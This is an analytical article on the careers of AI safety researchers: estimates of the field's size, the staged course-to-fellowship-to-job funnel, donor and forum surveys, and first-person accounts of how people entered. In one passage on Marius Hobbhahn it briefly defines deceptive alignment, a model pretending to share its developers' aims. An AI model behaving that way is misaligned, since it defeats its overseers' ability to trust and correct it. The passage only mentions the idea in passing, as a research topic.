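# How AI safety researchers arrived in the field: documented backgrounds and career paths

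## The staged funnel and the kinds of evidence about careers

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Its technical side includes alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against them) and evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour). Its governance side covers the laws, standards and institutions that shape how companies and states build and use AI.

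AI safety researchers work on the safety teams of AI companies, in universities, at nonprofits, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and alone on grants. The occupation is new and has no licence or standard degree. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. Those who train and advise newcomers usually describe the way in as a staged funnel: people hear of the field, take a course, do a fellowship and get a job, with fewer people at each stage. Findings about how closely real careers have followed that order depend a good deal on which people are counted and how they are asked.

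### Who counts, and how many there are

The field has no agreed boundary. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, an August 2026 news report, describes it as "a coalition of camps" in which some researchers check whether models do what they should, others worry about human extinction, and others study present harms such as bias and the treatment of the workers who train models. Most of the data on careers comes from organisations concerned with catastrophe, because they fund and run the training programmes and want to know what participants did afterwards. A university researcher who studies algorithmic bias may well consider her work AI safety but appear in none of this data.

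Weronika Zurek reviewed about three years of writing on AI safety hiring for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) and warned that many posts don't define "research". The word usually means technical research but sometimes includes legal and policy work. For a question about research careers, it makes sense to include technical and governance research and exclude operations, grantmaking and field-building (bringing people into the field and training them), though many sources count all of these together.

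The best available estimate of the field's size comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). He estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, 1,100 in all. (Two people working half time make one full-time equivalent.) He listed organisations, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and then made what he calls an "intuitive guess" at how many of its staff worked on safety.

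In McAleese's tables, each employer's share of the field depends on whether non-technical staff are counted. He lists 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, which together make up 15 per cent of the technical field. If the 20 governance staff he lists at OpenAI and DeepMind are added and the total is measured against all 1,100 people, the companies' share drops to 10 per cent. Government's share rises when non-technical staff are included, because the UK institute's 50 technical staff make up about 8 per cent of the technical field, while British, European and American government bodies hold some 17 per cent of the non-technical posts. Any reported share of "AI safety researchers" who work in government, hold doctorates or once did a fellowship likewise depends on who is counted as a researcher.

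Of his 500 non-technical workers, 79 belong to organisations that his table labels as advocacy, so the figure is not a count of governance researchers. The technical list includes 20 people at MATS and 18 at Constellation, which exist largely to train and host researchers.

The total may be too low. A count by organisation misses most people who work independently, and only two technical entries are for a single named person. It also misses company staff who spend part of their time on safety, a weakness McAleese acknowledges. One reader noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upward since his 2022 estimate, and suggested that he was still undercounting by 50 to 100 per cent, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed his model, which now assumes that each organisation has had its present number of staff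 every year since its founding. These changes explain much of the revision to past years, but they do little to show whether the present figure is complete.

Other counts are hard to reconcile with McAleese's. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She meant that as a small number, but a full airliner carries a few hundred people, well above the 110 in McAleese's tables. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses, with nearly 1,000 former students now in full-time AI safety roles. In a field of 1,100, that would mean nine in ten workers had taken a BlueDot course, which is not believable. More likely, BlueDot counts many jobs as safety roles that McAleese would leave out, and the field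 grew somewhat between the two counts.

No comparable headcount exists for 2026, and Zurek lists one among the things she most wants published. If McAleese's growth rates (21 per cent a year for technical staff, about 30 per cent for non-technical) held for another year, the field would have reached roughly 1,400 people by autumn 2026. This estimate is extrapolated from guesses, so it is useful only as an indication of scale.

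### The funnel, stage by stage

Field-builders also call the funnel a pipeline, and in 2026 they wrote a good deal about where people drop out of it. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* divides the pipeline into discovering AI safety, starting to care about it, upskilling, and choosing a job. The "readiness grid" in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts several dozen programmes by how prepared an applicant should be.

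Someone might first hear of AI safety from Rob Miles's YouTube videos or a university student group. They then take a structured introduction with a low bar for entry, such as BlueDot's technical or governance courses. A conference or retreat may then persuade them to consider working on safety full-time. After that they need some research to show, which they can produce in a first mentored project through a programme such as SPAR.

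The next stage is a competitive fellowship, a funded and mentored research placement. MATS (2026) offers ten weeks with a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or a nonprofit such as Redwood Research, a $5,000 monthly stipend, and housing, meals and travel. On the governance side, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* gives fellows three months to work on a research project of their choice. The last stage is a job, for instance at the UK institute or on a company's safety team.

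The middle of this sequence is less settled than it looks in a diagram. The grid puts SPAR in the same row as ERA. One commenter called that "wild" because he would separate part-time unpaid programmes from full-time paid ones, and both from a small elite tier. The grid's author used an AI model to fill it in and concedes that the placements are "somewhat vibes based".

The stages are also recent. *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* dates the large-scale conversion of interested people into workers from 2022 onwards. BlueDot and MATS both began in 2021, so a researcher who entered the field in 2016 could not have come through either.

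Field-builders use the funnel to find the stage at which people drop out and design something to retain them. Career advisers use it to suggest a next step, and programme staff use it to redirect people they turn down. The readiness grid's author collected rejection letters from 20 organisations and found that almost half recommended BlueDot, in effect sending the applicant back a stage or two. The author adds that this can be maddening for people who have already taken BlueDot's courses. AI companies have adopted the same language. OpenAI presented its Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, as a way to develop "the next generation of talent".

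Some employers use the stages as evidence about candidates. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a set of 25 interviews from 2026, five people on the hiring side described screening questions about whether candidates had attended events, joined programmes and learned the field's vocabulary. If that practice is common, the funnel is partly self-fulfilling, because skipping the earlier stages makes an applicant look weaker.

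The fellowship stage has grown very large relative to the field. In her April 2026 review, Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes during the year, about twice the number of people McAleese had counted in the whole field a few months earlier. 80,000 Hours reports a similar estimate from the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation, of around 2,000 research fellows and 300 others. For governance and policy, Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships and guessed that together they produce a number of fellows in the mid-hundreds each year. None of these figures is broken down by programme, and they may count some people twice, since field-builders complain of "fellowship hopping" from one placement to the next.

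Getting in is still hard. Zurek reports, from her own then-unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. At 3 per cent, a programme receives about 33 applications for each person it accepts. The same people apply to several programmes, so the number of people who miss out is smaller than the number of rejections. She also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for.

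### What the funnel predicts

Taken strictly, the picture leads one to expect five things of actual careers:

1. Earlier stages come before later ones. A researcher took the course before the fellowship, and did the fellowship before getting the job.
2. Most people at a late stage passed through the earlier ones. Among those with jobs, direct arrivals from outside should be rare.
3. Movement runs one way. People do not go back to a fellowship after a job, or leave the field and return.
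4. Entry comes early in life, during university or soon after it.
5. Numbers fall at each stage.

Few field-builders would accept all five. The *Complete overview* warns against reading its diagram too literally, and its list of people to recruit includes mid-career professionals in security, policy, economics and several other lines of work. GovAI invites applications from experienced researchers and policy professionals as well as beginners. The expectation of early entry comes more from the people the funnel's programmes have mostly served than from the logic of a funnel. Zurek says the field has strong pipelines for young researchers but too few senior researchers to supervise them.

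Falling numbers are the least demanding of the five, since any programme that turns applicants away will produce them. Order is more interesting, because a single career can contradict it. One commenter on the *Complete overview*, a mid-career grantmaker rather than a researcher, had known vaguely of AI safety for years. He became serious about it only after seeing a job advertisement from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work (until recently called Open Philanthropy). His application was turned down, but it led him to take his first BlueDot course.

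### Looking back and following up

First contact is when a person first meets the ideas that later lead to safety work, and entry is when they start their first sustained safety research, paid or funded. For example, a student might read an essay on AI risk at 19, take a physics degree, work for some years at a bank and begin a funded research fellowship at 28. Her first contact would be at 19 and her entry at 28, because the fellowship counts as entry whatever job follows it. A survey question about how she "got into AI safety" could yield either age, and the two answers support quite different views of how young people are when they arrive.

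Evidence about careers comes in two kinds. Retrospective evidence starts from people now in the field and asks about their past. Follow-up evidence starts from everyone who joined a programme and records where they are later. Suppose an institute employs 50 safety researchers and 40 of them took the same course. Retrospective evidence would show that 80 per cent of the researchers took it. If 1,000 people took the course and only those 40 ended up in safety research, follow-up evidence would show that 4 per cent of the students became safety researchers. Both figures are correct, but only the second helps a prospective student estimate her chances of becoming a safety researcher.

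Reading the 80 per cent as the student's chance of success is survivorship bias, the error of judging a path only by those who completed it. The figure leaves out the other 960 students because none of them works at the institute. Many people are in the same position. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on conversations with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to join the field. They had worked for 15 years on average, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the attempt. Many were seeking operations, policy or communications work rather than research. Until they find work in the field, even a carefully designed survey of its staff will not reach them.

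Follow-up evidence starts from a programme's list of participants, so it leaves out everyone who reached the field without that programme. It also depends on finding people again and getting them to answer. A low response rate (the share of those asked who answer) matters when the people who answer differ from those who don't. A former student with a new job in AI safety has good news to report, while one who gave up after repeated rejections may not reply. If 200 of 1,000 former students reply and half of them work in safety, the 50 per cent applies only to those 200, and the share among the other 800 could be much higher or lower.

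The retrospective evidence on AI safety careers consists mainly of two Coefficient Giving surveys of people already working in the field and researchers' own accounts of how they arrived. Follow-up evidence comes from an introductory course, MATS records, and an attempt to trace former fellows of several programmes through LinkedIn. Separate, more limited evidence covers people who came from other careers and those who changed employer or left for a time.

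## Surveys of people already working in the field

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) asked people who work on catastrophic risks how they came to do so. It mainly wanted to know which programmes, writings and people had influenced them, so that it could decide what to fund. The published results include much about education and first contact but very little about age at entry. They also rarely distinguish AI safety researchers from other respondents.

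### Who answered in 2020

The 2020 survey was for people who did, or were considering, what Open Philanthropy called "longtermist priority work". Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future should be a leading moral priority. In practice, the work meant reducing risks from advanced AI, preventing biological catastrophes, or strengthening effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find how to do the most good with their money and careers.

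People could not volunteer for the survey; Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in these fields to nominate others, and it set four conditions. Nominees had to do such work or be interested in it. Open Philanthropy or one of its advisers had to expect the nominee's career to do an unusual amount of good, and had to have formed that opinion, or raised it considerably, since mid-2017. Nominees also had to know effective altruism, or someone in it, well enough not to find a long and personal questionnaire strange. To give advisers a common standard for the second condition, Open Philanthropy asked them to imagine that the nominee had been magically barred from their field. An adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to the adviser's second-favourite organisation to undo this.

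Open Philanthropy sent 242 invitations and received 217 completed surveys, a response rate of about 90 per cent. Each respondent could take $200 or send it to a charity, and most of them probably spent about three hours on the questions. Because so few people declined, the makeup of the sample depended almost entirely on who was nominated.

The fourth condition matters most for studying routes into the field. Familiarity with effective altruism was close to an entry requirement, so the survey cannot measure what share of safety researchers arrived through the movement. A machine-learning professor who took up safety after reading a colleague's paper, and who had never met an effective altruist, would probably not have been invited. Some of the advisers also worked for organisations that the questionnaire covered.

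AI safety researchers were only some of the respondents to *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), which sorted people by the work they seemed likely to do in the medium term. The categories included technical AI work, AI policy, community-building, wider government policy and theoretical research on global priorities. There was also a large "unsure/unclear" group, mostly people whose plans had not settled, and Rose attributes its size partly to the respondents' youth. About 15 per cent of respondents had a clear interest or experience in more than one cause, and Rose used judgement to assign them to a category. The figures on education and age cover all respondents, so they combine technical researchers with others, such as student organisers.

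Open Philanthropy also weighted each respondent by how much good it expected their career to do. Advisers set the weights from a short summary of each person's CV and plans, often without knowing the person, and staff averaged them. Most weights were below 100 and a few were far higher, so a handful of people could shift a weighted result. People with longer records tended to receive higher weights because they had had more time to do something impressive. Unweighted counts describe researchers' backgrounds better, so the percentages below are unweighted unless marked otherwise.

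### Education and first contact

In 2020, 39 per cent of respondents held a doctorate or were working towards one, and because the group was so young, some of the others would have started one later. Sixty-eight per cent had studied a STEM subject as undergraduates or graduates. Rose counted biology and computer science as STEM, but not economics. With the weights applied, the STEM share rises to 75 per cent, so the people advisers rated most highly were somewhat more likely to have a technical degree.

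About 61 per cent of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, on a list Rose made by averaging two published rankings. Some 44 per cent had taken their undergraduate degree at one, compared with roughly 15 per cent in a 2019 survey of effective altruists in general. Part of that gap probably arose because advisers nominated people they already knew and expected to do well, which favours graduates of famous universities. Two research institutes in the same network, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, were in Oxford, which also raised that university's numbers for graduate study. The 61 per cent figure is good evidence about whom Open Philanthropy and its advisers had noticed by 2020, but weaker evidence about who does AI safety research.

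Open Philanthropy asked respondents how old they were when they first learned about effective altruism or similar ideas, and about nine in ten answered. The mean age was about 21 and the median was 20. About 27 per cent were 18 or younger. Respondents might have begun safety research many years later or not at all.

Some of the reported ages are when people first encountered something other than AI safety. The survey question also covered the idea of using one's resources to do as much good as possible, work on global catastrophes, and the writings of the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer thinking. Someone who watched a talk about effective charities at 17 and first took an argument about AI seriously at 23 would have answered 17.

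Because the pool was young, it also had less room for late first contacts. A respondent aged 26 in 2020 can't report having first met the ideas at 40. People who would first hear of them in mid-career, in 2023 or 2025, could not yet have been nominated, and an older professional with no links to effective altruism would have failed the fourth condition. Choosing people this way would itself tend to lower the average age at first contact.

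Open Philanthropy hoped to reach recent arrivals but only partly succeeded. It asked for people who had come to its advisers' attention after mid-2017, but the median respondent had first met the ideas in 2015. It inferred that people typically took two to four years to go from first hearing of effective altruism to being active enough for an adviser to notice them. Added to the mean age of 21, this suggests that the average respondent was between about 23 and 25 when an adviser noticed them. The estimate is rough because it combines group averages instead of using each person's dates. Coming to an adviser's notice is also different from entering the field. Some respondents were still students with no settled plans, while others may have done funded research for a year or two before anyone mentioned them to Open Philanthropy.

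People first encountered the ideas in more varied ways than the funnel's opening stage suggests. Another person played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36 per cent), for example a friend who recommended a website. Friends, partners and relatives were central in roughly a quarter of cases. No individual had introduced more than two respondents. The remaining respondents had come across the ideas through books, blogs, websites, university classes or events held by local groups. About 6 per cent volunteered that they had found two strands separately, such as a rationalist forum and a charity evaluator, and only later learned they were connected.

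On average, respondents said the best age to hear about the ideas would have been 16, four years before they typically did. Rose warns in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey is "primarily data about success stories". It left out people who met the same ideas at 16 and disliked them, which limits how far the result supports outreach in schools.

Respondents also divided the credit for their careers among different influences. By one measure, based on the few largest influences on each person, about 40 per cent of the credit went to organisations, 30 per cent to interactions with particular people, 15 per cent to books and other writing, and 10 per cent to local groups and discussion forums. So particular people mattered a good deal even to respondents who first came across the ideas on their own. Rose thinks most of the influences recorded in the survey took effect between 2015 and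 2018, before BlueDot or MATS existed.

### The 2023 survey

Results from the second survey appeared in March 2026. Bergal (2026) used them in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* to argue that more people should go into field-building, which she calls capacity-building. She is a grantmaker on the Coefficient Giving team that funds this work. The respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Like the 2020 respondents, they were either working on global catastrophic risks or "relatively likely" to do so.

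In one question, respondents were asked to name the four most important influences on their current career path. They had no list to choose from, and some wrote down a partner or their own curiosity. Coefficient Giving's staff sorted the answers by hand into categories that Bergal calls somewhat subjective. The table gives a selection, with the research training programmes in the last three rows.

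| Influence | Respondents naming it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research's training camps (MLAB and REMIX) | 7 | 2% |
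| MATS (then called SERI MATS) | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 5 | 2% |

Yudkowsky was one of the first to write about the dangers of advanced AI, and the other four authors are philosophers. Together the five received 92 mentions, more than the university groups did, although some respondents may have named more than one of them. A fair number of respondents counted reading among the four things that had most shaped their careers, whereas most diagrams of the funnel show it only as one way of hearing about the field.

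Many answers fall outside the named categories. If every respondent had given four answers, there would have been 1,316, but all the categories Bergal lists, including those left out above, add up to about 430. Some people probably gave fewer than four, but a large share of what respondents considered decisive must still have been too personal or too scattered to form a category with five mentions.

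The low scores for research training seem surprising if people enter the field through a staged funnel. MATS, Redwood's camps and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course (the forerunner of BlueDot's courses) received 18 mentions in all, so at most 5 or 6 per cent of respondents named any of them.

Timing explains much of this. Bergal cautions that the answers mainly reflect what happened to people between 2020 and 2022, when MATS was still new.

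The question's wording also put training programmes at a disadvantage. People who apply to a research fellowship have usually already decided to try AI safety research. If a funder asks what influenced their career, they may name the student group where they first argued about the subject and the book that persuaded them, and leave out the ten-week programme where they learned to run experiments. The 2 per cent for MATS is the share of respondents who ranked it among their top four influences. The share who had attended could have been several times as large, but it can't be determined from the table.

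The 329 respondents also include policy specialists and student group organisers, who had little reason to join a programme in technical alignment research, and this lowers the figures further. If only half the respondents were technical researchers, and all six mentions of MATS came from them, the share among researchers would be close to 4 per cent. That is still low, so the mix of respondents can explain only part of the result.

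By contrast, the three most common answers in the table all have close ties to effective altruism. Bergal believes that before 2023 many more people reached impactful safety work through that movement, and that people now more often encounter AI safety directly. If she is right, researchers who arrived in 2025 or 2026 would give noticeably different answers, probably including more courses and fellowships. Coefficient Giving has not run a third survey to test this.

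### The 60 per cent figure

Bergal's main finding is that 60 per cent of respondents named, among their four influences, at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. The team has supported university groups, 80,000 Hours, MATS, BlueDot, the effective altruism conferences and many workshops. A respondent counted towards the 60 per cent whether the influence was a summer fellowship or one useful conversation with a careers adviser.

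The funder had an interest in the answer because it ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. It found some of the respondents through field-building organisations, and people found through a programme's records are more likely than most to credit that programme. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought the funder's projects to mind. Bergal raises both problems and writes that her team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data, but she gives no corrected figure.

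The size of the error depends on how many people came through those organisations, which she does not state. Suppose 100 of the 329 respondents did, and 90 of them named a funded programme. About 197 respondents (60 per cent) named one in total, so 107 of the other 229 would have done so, or 47 per cent. If instead 150 came through those organisations and 135 of them named a programme, the share among the rest would fall to about 35 per cent. Either way, a substantial minority of people with no such connection would have named a funded programme unprompted. The survey is reasonable evidence that organised outreach mattered to many people in this network, but much weaker evidence for the exact figure or for applying it to the whole field.

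Naming an influence is also a weaker claim than saying one would have done something else without it. A physics student who already worried about AI might say her university group influenced her greatly, even if she would have entered the field a year later without it.

80,000 Hours has since repeated the result without most of its qualifications. It says the funder surveyed "several hundred people in the field" and that "over 60%" of them cited a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. The "over" may reflect an unrounded figure, since Bergal commented on drafts of the article. Calling the respondents "people in the field" is a bigger change, because some were only likely to do such work and the survey concerned catastrophic risks in general. The article also omits the date, so a reader in 2026 could easily take the figure as current.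 A fifth of the respondents named 80,000 Hours, which is one of the projects in question.

### Surveys by other organisations

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 people, all of whom considered themselves technical alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). It recruited almost all of them through a post on LessWrong, the rationalist forum, and promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. The donations came to $3,720, enough for 93 people, which suggests that some of the 125 did not qualify.

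Most of the respondents were under 30, and 84 per cent were men. Berg and colleagues also report about nine men for every woman, which is consistent with the 84 per cent only if about 7 per cent of the sample gave another answer or none. About 40 per cent had been involved in alignment for two years or more, so the majority had arrived since the spring of 2022. Yet 18 per cent were leading an alignment organisation or helping to lead one. Some of these organisations were probably very small, given how many leaders there were in a sample with so many newcomers.

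Unlike the 2020 figures, these answers give some indication of age at entry. At least half of the respondents were under 30 and already doing alignment research, so they must have started in their twenties or earlier. The published summary does not show when the older respondents started or whether they had other careers first.

The survey recruited respondents through an appeal on a forum, so it reached people who read the forum and had 15 minutes to spare. One reader suspected that the sample was more junior and less involved than the phrase "alignment researchers" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of respondents had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for more than a year. That is a fair defence, but about a fifth had no funding and may not yet have entered the field. The survey is now two and a half years old, and fellowship programmes have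 expanded a great deal since, so its figures describe the field as it was then.

Two later surveys reached people whom the funder's advisers and the readers of LessWrong would often have missed. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and AI ethics what they thought of studies with human participants, and also recorded their backgrounds. They recruited mainly from attendees of a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, approaching those who had published at least one paper, held a senior post or met a similar standard. Of the 93 participants, 32 did technical research, 26 studied how AI systems and society affect each other, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on ethical or other normative questions.

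In Bo and colleagues' 2026 survey, 68 per cent of respondents held a doctorate or were working towards one, against 39 per cent in Open Philanthropy's 2020 pool. The two groups differ too much for the gap to indicate a trend. Bo and colleagues began with a research conference and looked for publications, and 71 per cent of their respondents worked in universities. Open Philanthropy's pool was young and included community organisers and people who had not yet chosen a field. Neither sample is representative, so neither figure reliably shows how common doctorates are among AI safety researchers. Respondents to the 2026 survey averaged 4.4 years of experience in safety or ethics research, so they were also a more established group than AE Studio's.

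The other survey, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), asked technical researchers which lines of work on AI reliability and security deserved more money. It invited 515 people, chiefly people who were first authors on important papers in 105 research areas, and 53 took part. About half of those who gave details about themselves worked in universities, and the most common length of experience was five to ten years. But the survey asked about experience in a person's area of expertise, which might be cryptography or hardware security, so a respondent with ten years' experience could have started applying it to AI safety only recently.

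## First-person accounts of how researchers arrived

Surveys record degrees, ages and influences, but seldom the order of events in a person's life. Interviews and autobiographical posts give that order for a few people at a time. Two collections together cover twenty people. One consists of eleven interviews from the early 2020s, and the other of nine stories in the March 2026 essay that also published results from Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey.

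### Eleven interviews for Nonlinear

*How to become an AI safety researcher* came out of a project at Nonlinear, an effective altruism organisation. Its author got the idea from an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with two researchers, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, about their careers, and wanted to do the same with a larger group. He talked to eleven people from a range of organisations, roles and subfields, and describes no other way of choosing them.

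Three institutions recur in their stories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), once called the Singularity Institute, is one of the oldest AI safety organisations. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was at Oxford. The last column lists each person's first sustained position in or near safety research.

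| Interviewee | Earlier field | First step | First post |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Data science, five years | MIRI summer fellowship, 2018 | Grant for independent research |
| Alex Turner | Doctorate in AI, unrelated to safety | CHAI internship, 2018 | Same doctorate, with a new topic and supervisor |
| Vael Gates | Psychology, then a neuroscience doctorate | Contact with CHAI while at Berkeley | Postdoctoral post at Stanford, joining safety and social science |
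| Justin Shovelain | Computer science, maths, physics | Singularity Institute fellowship | Technical safety research, later strategy |
| William Saunders | Computer science, then Google | MIRI fellowship and FHI internship | Ought, a research nonprofit |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Maths, then machine learning at IBM | FHI research scholars programme | Doctorate at Oxford |
| Dan Hendrycks | Computer science | Advice in his first year to go into AI | Doctorate at Berkeley |
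| Ethan Perez | Computer science, software engineering | A machine-learning project, prompted by 80,000 Hours | Doctorate at New York University |
| Stephen Casper | Biology and bioinformatics | CHAI internship | Doctorate at MIT |
| Scott Emmons | Maths and computer science | Reading in his student years | Doctorate at Berkeley |
| Ramana Kumar | Doctorate in formal verification | MIRI workshop | Grant-funded collaboration, then DeepMind |

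Gates told the interviewer that they should not count as a safety researcher, which leaves ten safety researchers. Shovelain had moved from technical research to strategy by the time of the interviews.

All eleven had studied a scientific or technical subject, and most had done research as undergraduates, though often not on safety. All of them knew the effective altruism or rationalist communities, and most were active in them. Three singled out *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and three mentioned writing by 80,000 Hours. The author also noticed how many had joined early-career programmes, with seven of the eleven going through a fellowship, internship or workshop at MIRI, CHAI or FHI. These small programmes were already doing some of what MATS later did on a larger scale.

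The author reports that three interviewees had dropped out of doctorates (the profiles identify only two, Shovelain and Saunders) and that almost everyone else had finished one or was working on one. Readers of the post doubted that this was typical of the field. One found that 12 of 24 technical staff at Anthropic held doctorates, nine of them in physics and none in machine learning. Another used websites and LinkedIn to count research staff who had at least started a doctorate, and found one in eight at Redwood Research, five in eleven at MIRI and half at the Alignment Research Center. The second reader admitted that these organisations may have unusually few doctorates, but the comparison still suggests that the interviews over-represented people with academic careers.

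The author warned that his interviewees were not a random sample and that readers should keep survivorship bias in mind, which the title makes easy to forget. When a reader asked whether he was recommending similar degrees, he said not exactly, but that people who want to do similar work benefit from knowing what others have done. A software consultant objected that the post could still send people down the wrong path. The consultant had started out doing a lot of embedded programming and would never recommend it to anyone who wanted the same job.

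### Nine stories from 2026

For *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal asked people whose work she rates highly how they came to do it and what had influenced them most. She chose people who had begun safety-related work within about the previous five years, and calls the selection "to some extent cherry-picked". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote his own account. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, summarised the other eight accounts, and Bergal published lightly edited versions alongside the contributors' own remarks on what had influenced them.

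Four of the nine work in research: Nanda, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Adam Kaufman of Redwood and Gabriel Wu of OpenAI. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, and Rachel Weinberg, who founded a conference, are field-builders. Max Nadeau and Catherine Brewer make grants at Coefficient Giving, and Aric Floyd presents videos about AI.

Hobbhahn started university in Tübingen in 2015, and in his first week someone handed him *Superintelligence*. He studied cognitive science, added a computer science degree, and went on to a master's and a doctorate in machine learning. In July 2022, according to the grant summary *Marius Hobbhahn*, he won $30,103 for nine months of independent safety research alongside the doctorate. He recalls that the grant left him with "no excuse anymore", because it settled his worries about money and showed that someone was willing to support him. He then paused the doctorate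 and joined MATS, where he worked on deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model pretends to share its developers' aims. He concluded that nobody was building tests for it, and in May 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research to do so.

Hobbhahn's CV also lists AI Safety Camp (a mentored research programme), an introductory reading group on AI safety, another grant, and a part-time fellowship at Epoch, which studies trends in AI. The Epoch job ran from June 2022 to April 2023, so it overlapped with the independent research and MATS. He won the 2022 grant seven years after the book, but he had already posted safety research online by then. His date of entry therefore depends on which early work counts as sustained and funded.

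Kidd came across LessWrong at school, but he did not think highly capable AI was close until about 2020, when effective altruism brought him back to the subject. By then he was doing a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland and helping to run its effective altruism group. His concern moved from climate change to nuclear winter and then, after he read Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, to AI. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and applied to FHI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research institute, but both rejected him.

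Kidd then joined the MATS pilot, where Wentworth, one of the Nonlinear interviewees, mentored him in the research phase. During that phase he sent an organiser a document on how he would improve the programme, and the organisers invited him to join them. He has co-led MATS since late 2022. He did alignment research only briefly before turning to field-building, so his story is better evidence about how someone enters research than about how they stay in it.

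Kaufman's path was much shorter. He joined an AI safety reading group when he arrived at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. He met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, at a retreat, then applied to MATS and did the programme at Redwood. He enjoyed it enough to take time off from his degree and has worked at Redwood since.

At another retreat, Nadeau met someone who offered him work as a teaching assistant at Redwood's training camp, with three weeks to learn the material. He expected to be in the San Francisco area for three days but stayed six weeks. He then took a semester off college for an internship at Redwood, and a contact he made there had offered him the grantmaking job by the time he graduated. Weinberg, who had already helped run retreats and a conference, spent a semester away from university studying AI safety and decided that research did not interest her. She worked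 as a web developer for a while and later went back to organising events.

Brewer's story comes closest to the staged funnel. She found 80,000 Hours through an internet search before university, joined Oxford's effective altruism group, did the ERA fellowship and then the GovAI fellowship, and applied for a job as she graduated, though in grantmaking rather than research. Neither collection includes anyone who was working mainly as a governance researcher, so these accounts provide little evidence about how governance researchers enter the field.

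### Interrupted degrees, rejections and chance meetings

Classifying researchers by qualification alone would group Hobbhahn with conventional academics. It would also hide that Turner changed his subject and supervisor while staying in his doctoral programme. Saunders left his doctorate before writing a thesis, and Shovelain left his after joining the Singularity Institute. Ziegler, whose interview inspired the Nonlinear project, left a machine-learning doctorate at Stanford. According to *AI safety researcher career review*, he then spent six weeks preparing for an OpenAI interview and got the job, whereas the doctorate might have taken six years.

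For most of these people, leaving a degree was less risky than it sounds. Shovelain had a fellowship, Kaufman had a place at Redwood, and Nadeau took a single semester off and then went back. Their accounts do not show what happens to students who leave without an offer.

Short biographies leave out rejections even more often than unfinished degrees. Ryan Kidd's official MATS profile mentions his doctorate and some independent alignment research but not the two institutes that rejected him. Yet when Kidd ranked seven influences on his career for Bergal, he put his failed application to the Center on Long-Term Risk sixth, ahead of the research phase of MATS, because it had introduced him to ideas he still uses.

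Chance also plays a large part. Nadeau calls his invitation to the retreat "extremely random", and Kaufman thinks a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub probably got him his job. Wentworth left a startup in 2018 just as MIRI researchers published a series of essays that resembled his private work on the nature of agency. But Nadeau and Kaufman had their lucky conversations at retreats full of people who worked on AI risk, and both were in touch with the safety community at Harvard before they went. Wu, from the same circle, remembers that older students kept prompting him to apply for things. A student at a university without such a group would have had fewer chance opportunities like these.

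The same names recur across the two collections. Casper helped Nadeau learn machine learning, Wentworth mentored Kidd, and three of the nine people in Bergal's collection came through Harvard. Twenty stories from one well-connected network are weaker evidence than twenty from unconnected people, because a single student group or mentor can influence several of them.

### Whether concern or skill came first

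In the funnel, people become concerned about AI first and gain skills later. Casper's path fits that order well. He was studying biology and bioinformatics when he read *Superintelligence*, which led him to switch to statistics and machine learning. Shovelain began reading about the risks around 2003 and chose his university courses with them in mind.

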